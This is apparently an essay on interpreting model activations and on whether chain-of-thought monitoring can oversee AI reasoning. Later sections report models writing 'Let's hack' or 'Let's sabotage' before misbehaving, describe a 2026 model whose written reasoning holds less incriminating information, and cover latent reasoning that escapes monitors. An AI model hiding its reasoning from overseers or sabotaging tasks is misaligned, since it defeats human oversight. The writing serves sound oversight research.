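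The 2025 study used 25,000 photographs, each with about 36 English names from different people. The researchers trained networks on images from a fifth of the 442 most common names and tested them on images that none of those names described. More informative codes worked better on the new images. But the layout of the codes matched that of English word vectors best when the codes were about as informative as the English names, and codes more informative than that matched less well. The comparison used a simulated English speaker, so it can't show how well people would understand the codes.

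### Letting people choose the level of detail

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) involved people directly. The researchers used a variant of VQ-VIB to train image models at many levels of detail. On nature photographs, a detailed model had separate codes for categories such as birds and insects, while the simplest used two codes, roughly for plants and animals.

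The right level of detail depends on the task. One set of models had learned to recognise ten types of clothing and then had to sort them into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example of each. A model with an intermediate level of detail did best, at about 70% accuracy. More detailed models needed more examples, and simpler ones grouped together items that belonged in different categories. With 50 examples per category, the most detailed models were close to the best.

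The researchers then asked 80 people to pick the best of four models for this task. Of the 20 who saw pictures of what the codes stood for, 55% chose correctly. Of the 20 who saw only the models' reconstruction errors, 10% chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. Many of them picked the model with the lowest error, which was too detailed for the task. People who saw pictures from the original version of VQ-VIB did no better than chance.

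People can apparently judge the level of detail from a good display of a model's codes, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one question and a comparison between 11 people and 2. The participants also chose a level that would help the model learn, whereas an overseer has to find the level at which another person will understand a concept and act on it correctly. The categories were clothes, which the participants already had words for.

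### Telling someone about a position on a scale

Suppose a model's activations place a message at 8 on a scale of threat severity from 0 to 10, and an overseer has to tell a colleague. The overseer could use a word, a number, or two examples on either side. To compare them, assume that all severities are equally common and that the colleague guesses the middle of the range that each description leaves open:

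| Description | Range left open | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe", the top of three equal bands | 6.7 to 10 | 0.96 |
| "8 out of 10" | 7.5 to 8.5 | 0.29 |
| "Between these two messages", rated 7 and 9 | 7 to 9 | 0.58 |

The word doesn't show where in the band a message falls. It also exaggerates differences at the boundary, because messages at 6.6 and 6.8 get different words while messages at 6.8 and 10 get the same one. But the colleague understands the word at once, and it is enough if every message in the band calls for the same response.

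The number looks best in the table, but it works only if the colleague knows the scale. If the colleague would give an 8 to a message that is a 6 on the model's scale, the description is off by two points, however precise it looks. The number also doesn't show how far off the measurement might be unless the overseer adds a range.

Examples show what the scale means without requiring a shared definition, but they don't explain why one message ranks above another. If the message at 7 is "You'll regret this" and the one at 9 is "I know where you park, and I'll be waiting tonight", the colleague might conclude that the scale measures whether a message mentions a place. More pairs on different subjects would correct this, but they take time to read. Often the overseer's best option is to give the number with a range and an example near each end.

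### Concepts without a human word

Examples can also convey a concept that nobody can name, as in the lesson that four grandmasters took from AlphaZero. To find such concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They kept a direction only if positions chosen with it also helped another AI system learn to play similar positions.

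One concept would be hard to label. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king's defences, which could justify giving up the queen several moves later. The label "provoke a weakness" would cover the first move but leave out much of the plan. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

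The benefit varied between players. Schut and colleagues report that one grandmaster improved from 0 to 42% of puzzles correct, but another only from 38 to 44%. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned. The puzzles tested whether a player could apply a plan, not whether they could judge how strongly a position called for it.

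Another option is to invent a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained only the vector for each new word, so that "Give me a [new word] answer" produced answers like those in a set of examples. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the reply, they put it in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples each version closed:

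| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions work well on average, but the test measures their effect on a model, not on a human reader. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that means one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people wouldn't guess the meaning.

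A description can score highly for a behaviour other than the intended one. The description for wrong answers called for misspellings, refusals and random strings of characters. These count as wrong answers, but an overseer worried about plausible falsehoods would learn little from the description.

Most of these concepts already had human names, so the study mainly shows that people can give a model a word for something they have in mind. The closest thing to an unnamed concept was "answers that a stronger Gemini model finds more probable". A new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for examples in the prompt. Each new word has a single vector, so people would need several words, or a word they could combine with a number, to express a graded concept.

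### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers have also trained language models to translate activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that take another model's activations and a question in ordinary language. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the method adds the activations to the oracle's own at those positions. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the activation.

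An oracle can answer questions that nobody prepared a probe for, but its answers are unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented content and vagueness among the main problems. Oracles are also hard to test, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activation and answer from that. A correct answer would then be no evidence of how the model had interpreted the text. The paper's changes to training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

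An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to express it, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An overseer can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence either, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found to be too high. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree, but this would not remove an error the oracle makes every time.

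Training natural language autoencoders doesn't require questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other, which has only the earlier layers, rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. After initial training on text summaries, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the originals, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%.

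The method has helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time.

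The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually have the right theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) adds that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training, even though rebuilding improves.

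A claim about what the model is thinking is harder to check than a claim about the text, which an overseer can compare with the text itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that if a description mentions dogs when the text is a recipe, the claim is implausible, but the model could still be representing dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face this problem when descriptions indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested. Their evidence is indirect. Such descriptions are more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers make a test more realistic.

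The share of variance a description accounts for is a poor guide to whether it conveys a graded concept. If threat severity accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, a description could omit it and still account for 80%. The second copy might also recover the severity from turns of phrase that a person would overlook, much as Gemma treats "lack" as "short". To find out whether the words convey how severe the threat is, researchers would have to ask people to estimate the severity from the descriptions.

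### Whether people and models divide the world alike

Translation would be easier if models and people already used the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, holds that many different minds will converge on roughly the same concepts because the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful. In a well-stirred bath, for example, you can learn the temperature from any cupful, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one cupful by examining another. A person and a machine would both need the temperature to predict how the bath will behave.

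Critics reply that the usefulness of a summary depends on the scale at which someone observes the world and on what they want to predict. They also argue that current models resemble one another, and us, because they learn from human text and photographs. The colour experiments are open to a similar objection, since the networks received colours as coordinates in a space modelled on human vision.

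Chess provides a better test, because AlphaZero learned without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. This is evidence that shared data doesn't explain all the agreement, although AlphaZero and human players share the rules and the goal. Schut and colleagues also found that, at one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while positions from human games spanned 7,857. They treat this as a rough sign that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, but a network trained on its own games may simply represent those positions in more detail.

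When concepts are continuous, critics can't refute the hypothesis just by showing that people and models draw boundaries in different places. Two observers can agree on the temperature and still disagree about where "hot" begins. The languages in the colour survey use different categories, but one theory with one adjustable number accounts for much of the variation.

We can't infer from a shared scale that a model means what we mean by a word. A model could rank threats exactly as we do and still have nothing that corresponds to our boundary for "severe". In the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, networks that had to tell similar colours apart tended to develop more complex vocabularies, so the categories depended partly on the task. The spacing along a scale can also differ. GPT-2 represents years in calendar order, but further apart towards the present.

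An overseer can test whether a model's scale for a concept such as threat severity matches the human one by asking people to rank a set of messages by severity and comparing their order with the model's. If the orders match, a conversion table can correct for differences in boundaries and spacing. If the model ranks a detailed but harmless joke above a vague but serious threat, a conversion table can't fix the mismatch, because the model's scale measures something other than severity.

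## Reasoning passed on as words or as vectors

An overseer wouldn't need to translate a model's activations if the model wrote its reasoning in ordinary words. Many current models do this before they answer or act, and researchers call the text a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, a model instead passes a vector from one step to the next and writes nothing until it answers. "Discrete" and "continuous" here describe what the model passes between steps, whatever form concepts take within a step.

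### The two loops

Suppose a model has to work out how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. A model that reasons in text repeats four steps:

1. It runs the question, and anything it has written so far, through its layers. This gives an activation h at the last position.
2. It turns h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. It picks one token, such as "30".
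4. It looks up the input vector for "30", places it at the next position and returns to step 1.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a system built from GPT-2 that shortens this loop. After step 1, Coconut uses h itself as the input vector at the next position. A marker after the question switches this mode on. After a fixed number of these vectors, called "continuous thoughts" (six in the arithmetic tests), another marker switches it off, and the model writes its answer as text.

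Some methods fall between the two loops. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes one called Soft Thinking, which passes on an average of the tokens' input vectors, weighted by each token's probability. If step 2 gave "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the next input would be 0.6 times the vector for "30" plus 0.4 times the vector for "40".

Coconut needed training on written reasoning before it could reason in continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting with the first step and adding one more at each stage until only the answer remained as text. Training scored only the remaining text, so it did not reward continuous thoughts for preserving the words they replaced. Coconut solved 34.1% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A version that skipped these stages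 solved 14.4%, no better than a model that answered immediately (16.5%). A model that wrote out its steps solved 42.9%, using about three times as many tokens as Coconut.

On ProsQA, a test of logic about chains of categories, Coconut scored 97.0%, while the model that reasoned in written steps scored 77.5%. Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can hold several possible routes at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one too early. But the training stages seem to explain most of the gain. A version that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) later trained single models that could answer with or without latent reasoning, and found that Coconut's thoughts made no difference on ProsQA.

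### Seventeen bits and 57,344 bits

Alibaba's Qwen2 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17.2 bits (log₂ 151,936). A vector of 3,584 numbers stored at 16 bits each has 57,344 bits, about as many as 3,300 of those tokens can carry.

Both figures are upper limits. Text is partly predictable, so most tokens carry far less than 17 bits. The Pythia model in the codebook experiments had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles, so each token added about 3.5 bits on average to what the model could already guess.

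The limit for the vector is much looser, because later layers can't distinguish most of the possible vectors. For example, small changes within a stable region hardly affect the output. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that continuous thoughts often influenced the answer mainly through a few directions. If ten directions mattered, and later layers could distinguish 16 positions along each, a thought would carry 40 usable bits, a little more than the maximum for two tokens.

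A model that reasons in text also keeps a continuous state between steps. At each new token, its attention layers read vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, and those vectors never pass through the vocabulary. In a model with 40 layers, layer 11 can use what layer 10 computed fifty tokens ago. But information can only move up through the layers this way, and once it reaches layer 40, it can return to layer 1 only as a token. A chain of dependent computations can therefore be at most 40 layers long without written tokens, and about 4,000 with a hundred tokens.

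Tokens therefore limit long chains of reasoning much more than they limit the flow of information in general. A model could represent a suspicion about its user within 40 layers and carry that representation through a whole page of reasoning without putting it into words.

### Conditions for overseeing written reasoning

The case for overseeing a model through its written reasoning holds only if the words contain the reasoning and keep their ordinary meaning, and the model has to write them when a task is hard. Restricting the model to a finite vocabulary doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

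*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for overseeing models by reading their chain of thought. Its roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. They argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, because its depth is limited, and that people can by default understand what it writes. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think aloud, which a model might lose without becoming less capable.

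There is good evidence that models often reason through the words they write. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on two sets of logic problems, models trained to reason in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning before their answers settled. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

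These scores can fall from one model to the next. In documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Even in favourable cases, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, a chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

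Training may be able to reverse some of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output, the same quantity that rate-distortion theory uses. This improved monitorability in all three models whose chains of thought had become less informative through earlier training. However, high mutual information doesn't by itself require ordinary language, because a private code could predict the output just as well.

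The evidence on whether words keep their ordinary meaning is mostly reassuring. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words roughly as people do, because they learned to predict human text. They also warn that further training could weaken this tendency if it rewards only correct answers, since such training doesn't reward readability. OpenAI tested Astra and reported no evidence of hidden meanings in ordinary-looking reasoning text, though this is weaker evidence than showing that the words mean what they appear to.

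*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to track readability. A language model scores a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought could score well on both without having produced the answer. To test whether it did, Korbak and colleagues suggest altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

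The condition that has weakened most clearly in 2026 is that models must write out steps when a task is hard. AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

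*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long people take on tasks that Astra gets right half the time without written reasoning. The time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be as low as 8 or as high as 60. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

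Models' ability to reason without writing may keep growing even if developers never adopt latent reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of this link. Since lower perplexity is a central aim of training, developers would have to give up some general capability to avoid the effect. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It calls both this control and the ability to reason without writing imperfect proxies for monitorability.

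A 40-minute problem is still much shorter than many tasks people give to AI agents, so written reasoning should still be necessary for long projects. This helps oversight only if the most serious harms also require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them probably do, but treat it as an open question.

### What current frontier models do

Frontier models still reason at least partly in text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. AISI's tests included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which also writes its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than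 they had expected.

Astra also writes a chain of thought, but it reportedly does more of its reasoning between tokens. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the reported technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, in which the model runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If a 40-layer model ran all its layers twice, a chain of computation could be 80 layers long before the model had to write anything. Within each token, the loop passes on a vector, as Coconut does.

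Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, responded that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long tasks. But depth alone is a poor guide to how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, because better training lets it do more with the same number of layers.

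### What researchers can decode from latent reasoning

Continuous thoughts can sometimes be read. Coconut skips the step that turns an activation into token probabilities, but a researcher can still apply that step to each thought and look at the most likely tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for Coconut and for CODI, another latent-reasoning method, using versions of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. For the puzzle about Carmen, the top tokens at three of Coconut's thoughts were 30, 40 and 70, which are the times spent on crosswords and on sudokus, and their total.

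They then searched for complete solutions among the ten most likely tokens at each thought, letting the search also take starting numbers from the question. When the model's answer was correct, they found a valid solution 65 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Without the numbers from the question, the rate fell to between 8 and 17% for three of the four models, because their thoughts mostly held results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. As a check, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems and found them only 2 to 8% of the time.

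An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to build one from the thoughts alone. For each possible step, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should. For example, if the number of crosswords rose from three to four, the 30 should become 40. They made three such changes for each step. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 93% of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed at least one of the three checks, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong. The method therefore works worst on wrong answers, which an overseer would most want to understand, although a failure to decode could be a warning sign.

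The model may also not use the decoded steps to produce its answer. Aswal and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI with a control that went through Coconut's training stages. The control used fixed, learned vectors in place of Coconut's thoughts, so it passed no result from one thought to the next. Correct intermediate results still appeared in its activations more often than in CODI's. Finding such results in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model reasons by passing them along.

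The researchers also removed the thoughts and measured how accuracy changed:

| Model | Logic, with thoughts | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed in training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed vectors | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

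Coconut clearly depends on its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic. The version with mixed stages, though, did better at arithmetic without the thoughts. An overseer would have to repeat this test for each model and kind of task before treating decoded thoughts as an explanation.

Other researchers build a decoder into the model from the start. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) required the decoded reasoning to contain every intermediate result in the right order, a stricter test than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. Its decoder passed on about half of the questions, more often than any of the methods it was compared with. When the researchers changed a number in a question, the decoded reasoning usually changed to match, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other methods.

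*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces the continuous thoughts with codes from a finite codebook, but people still need a decoder to read the reasoning. In the published examples, the decoder got the mathematics right but sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls such errors inconsequential, which is fair for arithmetic, but they would matter to an overseer who wanted to know whose account an agent planned to use.

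Most of this evidence comes from small models and simple problems. However, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters and reports that changing thoughts along meaningful directions can improve the models' answers. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same decoding methods may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during its initial training, with less written reasoning to imitate.
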